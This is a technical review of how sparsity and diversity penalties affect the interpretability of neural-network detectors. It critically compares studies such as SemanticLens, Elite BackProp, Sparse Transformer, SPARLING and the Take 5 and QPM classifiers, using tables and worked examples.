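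In the similarity study, two of the three sets came from the same detector. Participants found the odd one out 85.6% of the time, whereas comparing embeddings found it more than 97% of the time. In the other two studies, the researchers filtered out careless participants using tasks with a known answer, such as a set that mixed images from two detectors. The computed scores correlated with the human judgements at above 0.74. The polysemanticity score was also a better predictor than clarity of how many themes people saw.

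This is good evidence that the scores measure how people perceive sets of images, but weaker evidence about how well people understand a classifier, because participants didn't have to predict when a detector would fire or explain a decision. The similarity study also discarded almost half of its results, partly by removing people whose confidence didn't fall as expected when the sets looked more alike. Removing them may have eliminated careless answers, but it may also have made the remaining answers agree better with the score. None of the studies tested the redundancy of a whole layer.

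People may not notice small differences in these scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which people answered 1,000 questions about which of two units had the more similar images. They chose the unit with the higher monosemanticity score 93.5% of the time when the scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7% of the time when they differed by less than 0.1. Jacquier and colleagues' penalty raised a score of this kind from 0.498 to 0.526 for CLIP. An average gain of 0.028 over thousands of units may well be real, but a person comparing two units whose scores differed by that much would probably do little better than guess.

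### Measures that improve by construction

Some interpretability measures are so close to the training penalty that they improve automatically. An l1 penalty pushes activations to zero, so a drop in the number of active detectors confirms that the penalty worked but doesn't measure whether people understand the classifier better. The same is true of the average cosine similarity between activations when training includes a cosine penalty.

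Both measures can improve while the explanations get worse. In the bird example, replacing the crest detector A with A′, which fires only on the crested jay, improves both measures, even though A′ misses the crests of cardinals.

An l1 penalty can also improve a measure associated with the diversity penalty. The cosine between unrelated detectors rises with their firing rates, so making detectors fire less often can lower an activation-based redundancy score without removing any duplicates. Ranjbar and colleagues evaluated their emotion classifier using the correlation between detectors, which is close to what the diversity penalty targets, and the share of activation in the top ten detectors, which is close to what the sparsity penalty targets. Improvements on these measures show that the penalties changed the detectors as intended, but not that people found them easier to understand.

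Redundancy based on image embeddings is less circular, because detectors can fire on different inputs and still have similar top images. Clarity, automated interpretation scores and human tests also use information that the penalties don't. These measures are therefore better evidence, unless researchers train on them directly or choose λ to maximise them on the same data.

Even these measures can rise because detectors die. Suppose a layer has ten detectors with a clarity of 0.6 and ten with a clarity of 0.2, so the average is 0.4. If the penalty kills the unclear ones and researchers leave dead detectors out of the average, as they did in the SemanticLens training experiments, the average rises to 0.6 without any detector becoming clearer. Explanations may still improve because they no longer contain the unclear detectors.

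### Are rarely active units easier to understand?

If sparsity itself made units interpretable, we might expect the least active units in existing networks to be the easiest to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in an appendix, using two measures of a filter's sparseness on the ImageNet validation pictures. One was the average share of positions in the filter's output that were zero or below. The other was the share of pictures on which the filter had no positive output anywhere, which is one minus its firing rate.

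The researchers found only a weak, non-significant relation between the first measure and how well people did, and no strong relation for the second. This counts against a large effect in ordinary vision models, but they could have missed a small one. They tested only 84 units in most models, collected about 30 answers for each unit, and used only extreme images.

Dreyer and colleagues found that units that fired more often were slightly clearer. They trained TopK autoencoders with 30,000 units on the final image representation of four versions of CLIP, keeping 64 active units per image. The correlation between clarity and firing rate was fairly weak and visible mainly on a logarithmic scale. Clarity had a much stronger correlation, 0.75 in one version, with how strongly a unit responded to its top 20 images. Dreyer and colleagues note that the firing-rate result contradicts the common assumption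 that sparsity promotes interpretability.

The result is weaker evidence against that assumption than it looks. With 64 of 30,000 units active, the average unit fires on about 0.2% of images, so even fairly frequent units are sparse compared with the detectors in an ordinary classifier. The clarity measure may also favour frequent units. On 50,000 test images, the top 20 responses of a unit that fires 20 times include its weakest, whereas those of a unit that fires 500 times are its strongest 4%. If strong responses are more consistent, the frequent unit will score higher on clarity even if both are equally easy to understand.

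By contrast, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that almost none of the units that fired often were clearly interpretable in a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The test mixed one intruder with four examples that activate a unit, and the unit counted as interpretable if at least half of the attempts found the intruder, compared with 20% by chance. The researchers therefore focused on less active units. The relation between firing rate and interpretability seems to depend on the model, the range of firing rates and the test.

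### When the sparsest code is not the simplest

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that a good explanation should be short in total, which isn't the same as using few active units. They measure its length in bits. If $L_0$ units are active out of $D$, and each activation takes $B$ bits to write down, the description length is at most about

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D).$$

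The term $\log_2 D$ is the number of bits needed to specify which unit is active. Having fewer active units usually requires a larger collection to choose from, so this term grows as $L_0$ falls. With $B=7$, the results for the language model GPT-2 are:

| Way of describing an activation vector | Active units | Units to choose from | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own units | 768 | 768 | 5,376 |
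| An ordinary sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One unit for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | about 10⁶⁰² | 2,006 |

(The network's own units need no identification bits because the code lists them all in order.) The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row because it multiplies the 7 bits by the 1,999 bits needed to identify the unit, but the formula adds them. With either figure, the sparsest code is longer than the ordinary autoencoder's. It would also be useless as an explanation, since each unit would stand for one memorised text.

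The bird example shows a milder version of the same conflict. The crest detector A fires on three of the four pictures and the red-plumage detector B on two, so an average of 1.25 detectors are active per picture. Replacing A with A′ reduces this to 0.75. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that such a split always lowers the number of active units when two patterns overlap. However, it doesn't always shorten the description. Specifying which detectors fire takes 1.81 bits per picture for both pairs if we describe each detector separately. If we instead mention red plumage only when there is a crest, the original pair takes 1.5 bits. The more readable detectors then have the shorter description, even though more of them are active.

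The researchers also trained autoencoders on handwritten digits, with different numbers of units but about the same reconstruction error. The sparsest had units resembling whole digits, and the densest had units for small fragments. An autoencoder between these two gave the shortest description, and its units resembled pen strokes that several digits could share. This supports the idea that an autoencoder can be too sparse, but the researchers judged the units by eye, and description length is only a stand-in for human understanding.

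### Why these correlations do not settle the matter

Comparing units within a network doesn't show what would happen if training made them all sparser. How often a unit fires depends partly on how common its pattern is. A grass detector may fire on a third of outdoor photographs and still be easy to interpret, while a unit that rarely fires may respond to an odd mixture of textures. A sparsity penalty changes what all the units respond to, rather than just selecting the ones that already fire rarely, and it can do so differently in each layer.

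The two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose that, without a penalty, two detectors fire on 40% and 60% of pictures and have clarities of 0.3 and 0.4. With the penalty, they fire on 2% and 10% and have clarities of 0.5 and 0.6. The more active detector is clearer in both networks, yet the penalty made both clearer. Conversely, a penalty could break clear, common patterns into fragments even if the detectors that fired least often had been the clearest beforehand.

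Similarly, the strong correlation between activation strength and clarity doesn't mean that stronger activations cause clarity, or that an l1 penalty must reduce clarity by making activations weaker. Rescaling a detector's activations and offsetting the change in the readout leaves its top images, and therefore its clarity, unchanged.

Comparisons that impose sparsity give more favourable results. In *Sparse Transformer*, a language model with TopK had an automated interpretation score of 0.866, against 0.667 for a model of the same width without it. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes an older experiment by Murphy and colleagues, in which sparse word vectors raised precision on a human interpretability test from 46% to 92%. The sparse method also required the vectors' values to be zero or positive, and the comparison method did not, so sparsity may not account for the whole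 improvement.

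## Experiments that impose sparsity during training

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* contains the most direct test of an l1 penalty on a classifier's activations. Four convolutional networks were trained on a small ImageNet subset of animals and objects, both without the penalty (λ = 0) and with it (λ = 80). The penalty applied only to the detectors just before the readout. The researchers then scored each of these detectors using the 50 test pictures that activated it most.

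| Network | Clarity (%) | Polysemanticity (%) | Redundancy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 45.0 → 60.2 | 91.5 → 67.0 | 84.4 → 44.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.7 → 56.4 | 89.3 → 87.7 | 89.1 → 70.7 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 → 52.1 | 83.3 → 83.2 | 81.6 → 52.9 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.6 → 48.0 | 84.8 → 71.8 | 79.1 → 82.8 |

Clarity rose by 9 to 15 points in all four networks. Redundancy fell sharply in three but rose in the VGG-13 with batch normalisation, which standardises each filter's outputs during training. Polysemanticity fell clearly in only two networks.

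Most of these changes are too large to be noise. The paper gives scores for three other unpenalised ResNet-50 networks that apparently have the same settings. Across all four unpenalised networks, clarity ranges from 44.3 to 47.7 and redundancy from 88.3 to 89.1, and the penalised network is well outside both ranges. But its polysemanticity is only 1.5 points below the lowest of the four. Rescaling can't explain the improvements either, because it would leave each detector's top pictures unchanged.

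### An average over active detectors

The penalty in this experiment differs from the usual l1 norm. For a layer with activations $a_j$, it is

$$\frac{1}{k^+}\sum_j |a_j|,$$

where $k^+$ is the number of activations that aren't zero. This is the average strength of the active detectors, so it doesn't count how many there are. In the bird example it equals 1 on every picture, both for the original detectors and for the two alternative sets, whereas the ordinary l1 penalty ranges from 1.25 to 2.25. Switching off a weak detector can even raise it. If two detectors have activations of 1 and 0.1, the average is 0.55, and without the weaker one it is 1.

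Training can still switch detectors off, because $k^+$ changes only in jumps and so doesn't contribute to the slope that gradient descent follows. The penalty pushes each active detector towards zero with strength λ/$k^+$, which grows as other detectors switch off. With λ = 80, the strength is 0.31 when 256 detectors are active and 4 when 20 are active. A λ of 80 is therefore less extreme than it looks, but it could still switch off many detectors.

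The researchers left dead detectors out of the scores and didn't report how many remained. Redundancy compares each detector with the most similar other one, so it tends to fall when there are fewer detectors, even if the penalty kills them at random. If the similarities were independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 511 would average about 0.60 and the highest of 25 about 0.50. The drop in ResNet-34 was 0.40, much larger than this difference of 0.10, so random deaths probably don't explain all of it.

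The results also don't include the accuracy of the penalised networks, so we can't tell whether the clearer detectors still support equally good decisions. The scores don't distinguish detectors for parts, such as a beak, from detectors for whole classes. A detector that fires only on flamingos would have very similar top pictures, but knowing that it fired would explain almost nothing about why the network classified a picture as a flamingo.

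### Clearer detectors can be more redundant

Dropout can also make detectors clearer, without any sparsity penalty. Switching off a random 40% of detectors at each training step raised clarity in the plain VGG-13 from 41.8% to 47.1%, but also raised redundancy from 81.6% to 85.1%. Both scores also rose in the VGG-13 with batch normalisation, while neither ResNet's scores changed by much more than a percentage point.

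The researchers suggest that duplicates protect a prediction when a random detector is missing. They also observed that detectors became more specific to one class with dropout. One detector in the plain VGG-13 responded to both sunsets and feathers, while its closest match in the dropout network responded only to flamingo feathers. With l1, as with dropout, detectors in the batch-normalised VGG-13 became clearer and less polysemantic but more redundant, so clarity alone is poor evidence that a penalty has removed duplicates.

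The same paper used a skin-cancer classifier to test whether readable detectors account for what a network does. The researchers trained it with the same penalty, at λ = 1, and used text labels to find detectors for irrelevant patterns such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin. They removed 40 of the 512 detectors before the readout. Adding a red tint to pictures without melanoma still lowered accuracy by more than 20%, so other detectors must also have responded to redness, although their labels didn't reveal it. The l1 penalty may have helped somewhat, since there was no unpenalised network for comparison, but it didn't make the labels a complete guide to the classifier's decisions.

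### Penalising detectors by class

Unlike plain l1, Elite BackProp, the 2021 method of Kasioumis and colleagues, exempts the filters that are most active for each class. During training, it adds up filter $j$'s activations over pictures of class $c$ to get a total $D_j^c$. The $K$ filters with the highest totals form the elite $E_c$ of that class, and $T_c$ is the lowest total in the elite. The penalty for a picture $x$ of class $c$ is

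$$\sum_{j \notin E_c} \frac{D_j^c}{T_c}\, a_j(x).$$

The penalty pushes hardest on filters just outside the elite, because the factor multiplying the activation is close to 1 for them and close to 0 for filters that have hardly fired on the class.

In the bird example with $K=2$, the elite for cardinals is the crest and red plumage detectors, and the elite for jays is the blue wing and crest detectors. No other detector fires on either class, so the penalty is zero. Replacing the crest detector with one that misses the crests of cardinals would lower a plain l1 penalty, but not this one. Two classes can share a detector without increasing the penalty, as long as it belongs to both elites.

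Kasioumis and colleagues retrained VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet, to recognise forest roads, highways and streets, and applied the penalty to its last convolutional layer during retraining. To measure how easily someone could describe the network's decisions, they trained a decision tree to predict its output from which filters were "on". They counted a filter as on when its activation was more than one standard deviation above its average. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if filters A and C are on and B is off, the picture shows a highway". Fidelity is the share of pictures on which the tree and the network agree.

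| Training method | Different filters in the rules | Rules | Fidelity | Hoyer sparsity | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 44 | 56 | 82.4% | 0.56 | 87.5% |
| Target activation level | 19 | 36 | 84.4% | 0.93 | 88.9% |
| Elite BackProp | 12 | 36 | 89.9% | 0.93 | 89.5% |

Hoyer sparsity runs from 0, when all activations are equal, to 1, when only one is above zero. The method in the middle row pushes each filter's average activation towards a low target. It made the network as sparse as Elite BackProp did, but the resulting rules used more filters and agreed with the network less often. This shows that how well simple rules can describe a network depends on both the amount of sparsity and which filters stay active for which pictures.

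The number of filters a person would have to understand before reading the rules fell from 44 to 12, but the rules did not get shorter. The trees had an average depth of 6 under every method, so explaining one picture could still take about six conditions.

The test also favours a penalty that uses class labels. A filter that turned on for highways would be ideal for the decision tree, even if nobody could tell what visual pattern it detected. Kasioumis and colleagues show one filter that responded to trees, roads and cyclists before the penalty and only to trees afterwards, and another that responded to traffic signs and trees before and only to traffic signs afterwards. Both changes are improvements, but the researchers chose the examples and didn't ask other people to identify the patterns.

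They recommend weight decay on the next layer to limit rescaling but left it out of the main experiments. Rescaling wouldn't have affected the rules anyway, because the threshold for "on" rises and falls with a filter's activations.

Elite BackProp had a smaller advantage over other methods on six kinds of animals from the Pascal photo collection. It raised fidelity from 57.7% to 72.7% and reduced the number of filters in the rules from 54 to 26. A version of TopK reached 71.2% fidelity with 48 filters, and its network was more accurate than Elite BackProp's (91.9% against 89.2%). Even with Elite BackProp, the rules disagreed with the network on more than a quarter of the pictures, so they described its decisions only roughly.

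### Separating sparsity from width

Sparse networks often have more detectors than dense ones, and extra detectors could improve interpretability on their own by reducing the need for patterns to share them. *Sparse Transformer* separates the effect of sparsity from that of extra detectors by training five-layer language models to predict the next token in simple children's stories. The models used TopK rather than l1 and covered every combination of seven widths and five settings for $K$, including no limit.

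Their main model has 8,192 detectors per layer, at most 8 of which can fire on a token. They used the automated interpretation score, on which guessing gets 0.5, to test written descriptions of 100 randomly chosen detectors.

| Model | Detectors per layer | Automated interpretation score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, similar prediction loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
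| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| TopK, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Making the dense model 32 times as wide raised the score by 0.10, and adding TopK at the same width raised it by another 0.20. The comparison with the 1,024-detector model also rules out worse prediction as the only reason the sparse model was easier to interpret. These results are strong evidence that TopK improved the descriptions, although all the models used the same random seed.

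The descriptions mostly capture strong activations. The researchers looked at 20 other randomly chosen detectors and found a specific concept for each, such as loud sounds, or the lesson at the end of a story. They describe one as responding to the colon or dash before something surprising, but at half its maximum strength it also fires on "a" in "a lion or a bear" and on "that day". The test gave strongly activating examples more weight, so the score probably overstates how well the descriptions fit a detector's weaker responses.

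### Trading width for sparsity

A tighter limit on active detectors makes predictions worse, but additional detectors can compensate. The researchers summarised the validation loss of their 35 models with the formula

$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of detectors per layer divided by 256. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%. To cancel that increase, $M$ has to grow by a factor of $8^{0.015/0.038}$, or about 2.3. The formula accounts for 94% of the variation in loss between the models.

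Going from no limit to $K=8$ requires a larger increase in width. The sparse model needed eight times as many detectors per layer as the dense model (8,192 versus 1,024) to reach about the same loss.

Very wide, sparse layers also lose detectors. With $K=8$, 3.5% of the detectors were dead at a width of 8,192 and 22.9% at 16,384. With $K=16$, 15.7% were dead in the wider model. This happened even though, every 1,000 training steps, the researchers assigned new random weights to detectors that almost never fired. The wider $K=8$ model still had more live detectors, about 12,600 per layer against 7,900. Further widening may help less, and the formula might not hold for larger models or more varied text.

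### Tracing a prediction through sparse detectors

For each of 16 story openings, the researchers also looked for a small group of detectors that could reproduce the model's prediction with all the others set to zero. For 15 openings, a group of at most 50 detectors kept at least 95% of the predicted word's probability. The median group size was 12. For a story about a hungry character named Jack, 11 detectors, including some for hunger and for the word "something", were enough to predict "eat".

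A group of detectors can be enough to produce a prediction without being necessary for it. Three detectors could reproduce the prediction "mirror" for a girl brushing her hair, but switching them off left about 90% of the word's original probability, so other detectors must have supported it too. The model therefore kept some redundancy despite strong sparsity, and this redundancy may not show up in an explanation that lists only the smallest sufficient group. Without matching tests on dense models, it isn't clear how much TopK shortened these explanations.

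Another experiment produced mixed detectors by training an ordinary dense layer of 1,024 detectors to imitate one of the sparse layers. On average, about 150 sparse detectors accounted for 80% of what a dense detector was associated with. One dense detector combined patterns related to body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. The dense layer was narrower than the sparse layer and had no TopK limit, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the mixing.

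Recovering sparse detectors after training only partly worked. A sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's outputs had the right number of units and the right $K$, but its closest matches to the true outgoing weights had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465. A method that learned to predict the layer's outputs from its inputs reached 0.709. Building sparsity into the original model makes this recovery step unnecessary, because the model's own detectors are the units to interpret.

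### Recovering patterns known in advance

Detectors can score high on interpretability without finding the patterns a task depends on. *SPARLING* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) tests whether detectors find these patterns, using tasks where the patterns are known. In one task, the network sees a noisy picture of three to six different digits arranged in a rough circle, and has to list them counterclockwise, starting with the smallest. It trains only on pictures and finished lists, without labels for the position or identity of individual digits.

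The network has ten detectors, each of which can fire at any of 10,000 positions. The rest of the network receives only their activations. Ideally, each detector would fire only on one kind of digit. A picture contains 4.5 digits on average, so only about 4.5 of the 100,000 outputs would be above zero.

To get this close to silence, the method uses a threshold $t$ and outputs $\max(0, z-t)$. This is the same formula as soft thresholding, but training sets $t$ directly so that each detector fires at a chosen share of positions. The share starts high and drops by a quarter whenever the network is accurate enough. Gupta and colleagues compared this method with l1 at five strengths:

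| Method | Outputs above zero | Firings away from any digit | Digits missed | Wrong detector | Error in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1, λ = 0.1 | 37% | 99.99% | 0% | 50.3% | 0.7% |
| l1, λ = 1 | 4.6% | 99.9% | 0% | 47.8% | 2.9% |
| l1, λ = 2 | 0.021% | 91.3% | 58.1% | 45.7% | 70.3% |
| l1, λ = 5 | 0.031% | 96.0% | 73.1% | 50.9% | 75.0% |
| l1, λ = 10 | 0.028% | 97.6% | 84.5% | 33.8% | 73.2% |
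| Adaptive threshold | 0.005% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The "wrong detector" column gives the share of digits that the network located for which the strongest detector belonged to a different digit, after the researchers had matched detectors to digits as favourably as possible.

With λ = 1, the network solved the task well and more than 95% of the outputs were zero. But its detectors still fired about 4,600 times on a picture with four or five digits, nearly always in the wrong place. They must have encoded the digits in some distributed way that the rest of the network could decode but a person couldn't. With λ = 2, the detectors fired only about 21 times per picture, but the network could no longer do the task.

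The comparison may be unfair to l1, because Gupta and colleagues describe no gradual increase in λ for the l1 networks. The adaptive threshold also failed when they skipped the gradual decrease. Starting at the final level of sparsity gave a list error of 68%, and starting one step short of it gave 71%, much like l1 at the higher strengths. The results are good evidence against a constant l1 penalty on this task, but l1 might have done better with a λ that rose slowly.

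The detectors often confused digits much more when they fired even two or three times as often as at the end of training. Giving every detector the same firing rate helped, because some came to represent several digits when all ten shared one threshold. Equal rates suit this task because the digits are equally common, but they would be a poor fit for patterns that differ greatly in frequency.

Greater sparsity made the detectors more accurate but the final lists less accurate. To find the cause, Gupta and colleagues froze the detectors, removed the threshold and retrained the rest of the network, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. The detectors had kept the necessary information, and the loss came from the threshold, which reduced their responses to "digit" or "no digit" at each position. Removing the threshold also restores the uncertain responses, so the more accurate network no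 longer has the same sparse explanation.

The researchers then tested whether changing the detectors changed the output as a person would expect. For instance, they replaced every firing for one digit with a firing for another and checked whether the list changed to match. Among examples the network had originally got right, this worked 99.3% of the time. The figure was 93.4% for recordings of spoken digits and 86.1% for pictures of mathematical formulas. This test gives stronger evidence than a clarity score because it checks both what the detectors represent and how the network uses them.

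Gupta and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a network can't get the lists right without finding the right patterns. The patterns must be well separated and contain all the information needed for the output, and each kind must sometimes affect it. The detectors must also fire exactly as often as the patterns occur. If a detector then fires unnecessarily or represents two digits, some digit is missing or ambiguous, which leads to mistakes in the list. However, the guarantee is very loose, because it only limits the detectors' error to a multiple of the network's error, and for the digit task that multiple is at least 70,000. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that the method works than the theorem is.

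Real data often breaks these conditions. In the task of predicting where cells cut and rejoin RNA, the relevant patterns could overlap. The method confused different patterns less often than random guessing, but it missed more of them. Even in the picture task with formulas, it often missed fraction bars, parentheses and plus signs, because the network could predict the answer without them. Training a detector layer only on final answers does not reward it for representing patterns that don't affect those answers.

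### What the comparisons held constant

Imposing sparsity made detectors more readable in all four experiments, which covered photographs, stories, spoken digits and artificial pictures. Because the results agree, the effect is unlikely to depend on one score or one kind of network. However, the methods and controls differ too much to give a single estimate of the size of the effect.

| Sparsity method | Most useful control | Main uncertainty |
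|---|---|---|
| l1 averaged over active detectors | Same four architectures without the penalty | Accuracy and number of dead detectors |
| Class-wise penalty | Another method with equal sparsity | Whether people recognise the patterns |
| TopK | Dense models with equal width or similar loss | Variation between random seeds |
| Adaptive threshold | Patterns known in advance | Performance on natural data |

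The evidence is stronger for sparsity in general than for l1. Only the first experiment found that l1 improved detectors, and it didn't test whether the classifiers remained accurate. In the last experiment, l1 either left the detectors unreadable or prevented the network from solving the task. A fairer test of l1 would raise λ gradually, compare networks of equal accuracy and count the detectors that survive. It would also have people predict the classifiers' decisions, which none of these four experiments did.

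## Experiments that impose diversity during training

A research group at Leibniz University Hannover has tested one diversity penalty in three successive image classifiers. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) introduced the penalty, the Feature Diversity Loss, in *Take 5*. They wanted each class to depend on about five detectors because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. With so few detectors, every duplicate wastes a large part of the explanation.

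The researchers first trained a ResNet-50 with the diversity penalty. They then used the method of Wong and colleagues to choose 50 of its 2,048 detectors and fit a sparse readout with an average of five non-zero weights per class. Finally, they fixed the readout and trained the rest of the network further so that the detectors could adapt to it. On four photo datasets, the final network was 97% to 100% as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-50. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the procedure also uses fewer detectors, a sparse readout and a second round of training.

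### Comparing where detectors respond

Before the averaging step, a convolutional detector has one output for each position in the picture. Let $m_j(p)$ be the output of detector $j$ at position $p$, $a_j$ its average over all positions, and $c$ the class that the network predicts. The loss gives each detector a score at each position:

$$s_j(p)=\frac{e^{m_j(p)}}{\sum_q e^{m_j(q)}}\cdot\frac{a_j}{\max_i a_i}\cdot\frac{|w_{cj}|}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_c\rVert}.$$

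The fraction with the exponentials is a softmax, which turns a detector's outputs into positive shares that add up to 1 over the picture. Multiplying by $a_j/\max_i a_i$ makes a detector count for little if its pattern is absent. Multiplying by $|w_{cj}|/\lVert\mathbf{w}_c\rVert$ does the same if the detector hardly matters for the predicted class. The loss then takes the highest score at each position and adds these up, with a minus sign:

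$$L_{\text{div}}=-\sum_p\max_j s_j(p).$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy plus $\beta L_{\text{div}}$, with β = 0.196 for ResNet-50.

Suppose a picture has four positions, and a beak detector and a wing detector have equal activations and equal readout weights. The beak detector's shares are (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the wing detector's are (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). The highest shares at each position add up to 1.6, and the weight factor is 1/√2, so the loss is −1.13. For two copies of the beak detector, the highest shares add up to 1 and the loss is −0.71. So the loss, unlike a cosine penalty on activations, lets beak and wing detectors fire on all the same pictures, as long as they respond in different places.

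However, location is an imperfect proxy for meaning. A detector for red feathers and a detector for wing shape may both be useful, but the loss penalizes them for responding in the same place on a red wing. Conversely, two wheel detectors can avoid the penalty if one responds to a car's front wheel and the other to its rear wheel, although a reader would call them duplicates.

### Training without the diversity loss

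Norrenbrock and colleagues repeated the whole procedure without the diversity loss. They measured diversity with diversity@5, which is calculated from the five detectors with the largest weights for the predicted class. At each position, they took the highest softmax share among the five, then added these up over all positions and divided by five. The score is 20% if all five detectors respond in exactly the same places and 100% if they don't overlap at all. The table gives averages over five runs for the final models with 50 detectors.

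| Photographs | Accuracy, ordinary ResNet-50 | Accuracy, no diversity loss | Accuracy, with diversity loss | Diversity@5, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species (CUB-2011) | 86.6% | 83.4% | 84.0% | 46.5% → 72.6% |
| 555 bird classes (NABirds) | 84.2% | 80.7% | 81.7% | 35.1% → 85.3% |
| 100 aircraft types | 90.0% | 88.1% | 90.1% | 44.0% → 73.9% |
| 196 car models | 93.2% | 91.1% | 92.0% | 43.7% → 74.8% |

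Even without the diversity loss, the small models kept 96% to 98% of the ordinary network's accuracy. The loss added 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points, which is more than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points). The explanations are also short without the loss, because the sparse readout sets the number of detectors per class.

The loss helped more before the second round of training, when it raised the accuracy of a model with 50 detectors and a newly fitted sparse readout by 1.8 to 2.5 points. In the full network with 2,048 detectors, it made almost no difference on either bird dataset and added 0.4 points on cars and 1.4 on aircraft. Duplicates evidently matter less when each class can use thousands of detectors, and further training can repair part of the damage when it has only a few. On ImageNet, the researchers started from a standard pretrained network instead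 of training one with the diversity loss. Further training raised the 50-detector model's accuracy from 44.8% to 72.8%, compared with 76.1% for the full network.

By contrast, the increase in spatial diversity comes almost entirely from the loss. When the readout was made sparse and training continued without this loss, diversity@5 ended slightly lower than in the full network. The increase is unsurprising, because the loss optimises something close to diversity@5.

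Greater spatial diversity doesn't always improve accuracy. One test removed the factor $a_j/\max_i a_i$, so the loss also pushed apart detectors whose patterns were absent from the picture. On CUB-2011, diversity@5 was 73.3%, about the same as with the full loss, but the gain in accuracy disappeared. On aircraft and cars, about half of the gain remained. A detector for an absent pattern has no correct place to respond, so this loss may only teach it to respond to background.

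The strength of the penalty also matters. When β was a tenth of the chosen value, diversity@5 on CUB-2011 rose by only two points and accuracy didn't improve. When β was above about 1, the diversity loss began to dominate training.

### Larger activations can inflate diversity

The softmax makes the diversity loss sensitive to the scale of the activations. Suppose two detectors have outputs of (2, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 0) over four positions. The same calculation gives them a diversity of 69%. Multiplying all their outputs by ten raises the diversity to nearly 100%, although the detectors still respond in the same places. Dividing the readout weights by ten then keeps the class scores unchanged and doesn't affect the other factors in the loss.

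This is the reverse of the rescaling loophole in an l1 penalty. Weight decay on the readout would even favor the larger activations, although weight decay on earlier layers limits them. An l1 penalty on activations would counteract them directly.

*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem in the score by replacing diversity@5 with SID@5, which divides each detector's outputs by their average size before applying the softmax. PIP-Net, a classifier whose detectors respond to very small regions, had a diversity@5 of 20.5% on CUB-2011, almost the lowest possible, but an SID@5 of 99.1%. The classifier from *Take 5* had an SID@5 of 88.2%, compared with 57.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so its detectors do respond in more varied places than the ResNet-50's.

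### Sharing five detectors among many classes

The 2025 paper's own classifier, also called QPM, has an even simpler readout. Each class's score is the unweighted sum of the activations of exactly five of the 50 detectors. One can compare two classes by listing the detectors they don't share. In an ImageNet example, the classifier distinguishes Rottweilers from Dobermans only by a head detector. As one would expect from that explanation, it mistakes a Doberman for a Rottweiler in a picture that doesn't show the head.

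The researchers used a score called class-independence to check that detectors represent general patterns rather than single classes. For each detector, they found the class that contributed most to its total activation and calculated that class's share. The score is one minus the average of these shares over all detectors. The table shows the results on CUB-2011.

| Classifier | Detectors, total / per class | Accuracy | SID@5 | Class-independence |
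|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 2,048 / 2,048 | 86.6% | 57.7% | 98.0% |
| Sparse readout on ordinary detectors | 809 / 5 | 78.0% | 55.4% | 97.8% |
| PIP-Net | 731 / 12 | 82.0% | 99.1% | 75.6% |
| *Take 5* classifier | 50 / 5 | 84.5% | 88.2% | 96.2% |
| QPM | 50 / 5 | 85.1% | 90.1% | 97.0% |

PIP-Net's detectors are spatially diverse, but many respond mostly to one class, so they explain little about a decision. The ordinary network's high class-independence of 98.0% doesn't mean that its detectors represent useful general patterns, because a detector that fired equally on everything would score 99.5% with 200 classes.

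The two compact classifiers probably avoid class detectors mainly because they have so few detectors. With 200 classes, five detectors per class and only 50 detectors in total, each detector serves 20 classes on average. The diversity loss may help a little. In Norrenbrock and colleagues' first study, when all 2,048 detectors were available to the sparse readout, it used 912 without the loss and 719 with it, so the classes shared detectors somewhat more, though many detectors still served only one class.

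QPM chooses the detectors and assigns them to classes by solving an optimisation problem, which raised accuracy over the earlier classifier by 0.6 points on CUB-2011, 0.7 on cars and 1.5 on ImageNet. The diversity loss doesn't explain these gains, because both classifiers start from the same network trained with it. The paper's ablations vary parts of the selection but keep the diversity loss, so *Take 5* remains the better evidence for the effect of the loss.

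### Adding l1 penalties

*DINO-QPM* combines the diversity loss with l1 penalties on activations. It leaves the image model DINOv2 unchanged and trains a small network to turn DINOv2's output for each image patch into detector activations. As in QPM, each class uses five of 50 detectors. After choosing the detectors, the researchers trained the small network further with the diversity loss, an l1 penalty on the activations at every position and another on the averages that enter the readout. Since the readout weights stay fixed at 0 or 1 during this stage, the network can't offset weaker activations with larger readout weights.

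Accuracy on CUB-2011 was 88.3%, versus 87.9% for an ordinary linear readout of DINOv2's whole-image summary. A more informative baseline is the same kind of small network before selection and further training, when it had 512 detectors and a dense readout.

| Small network on DINOv2 | Accuracy | SID@5 | Evidence on the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense readout, diversity loss only | 78.1% | 91.8% | 32.7% |
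| Five detectors per class, diversity loss and l1 | 88.3% | 90.1% | 95.0% |

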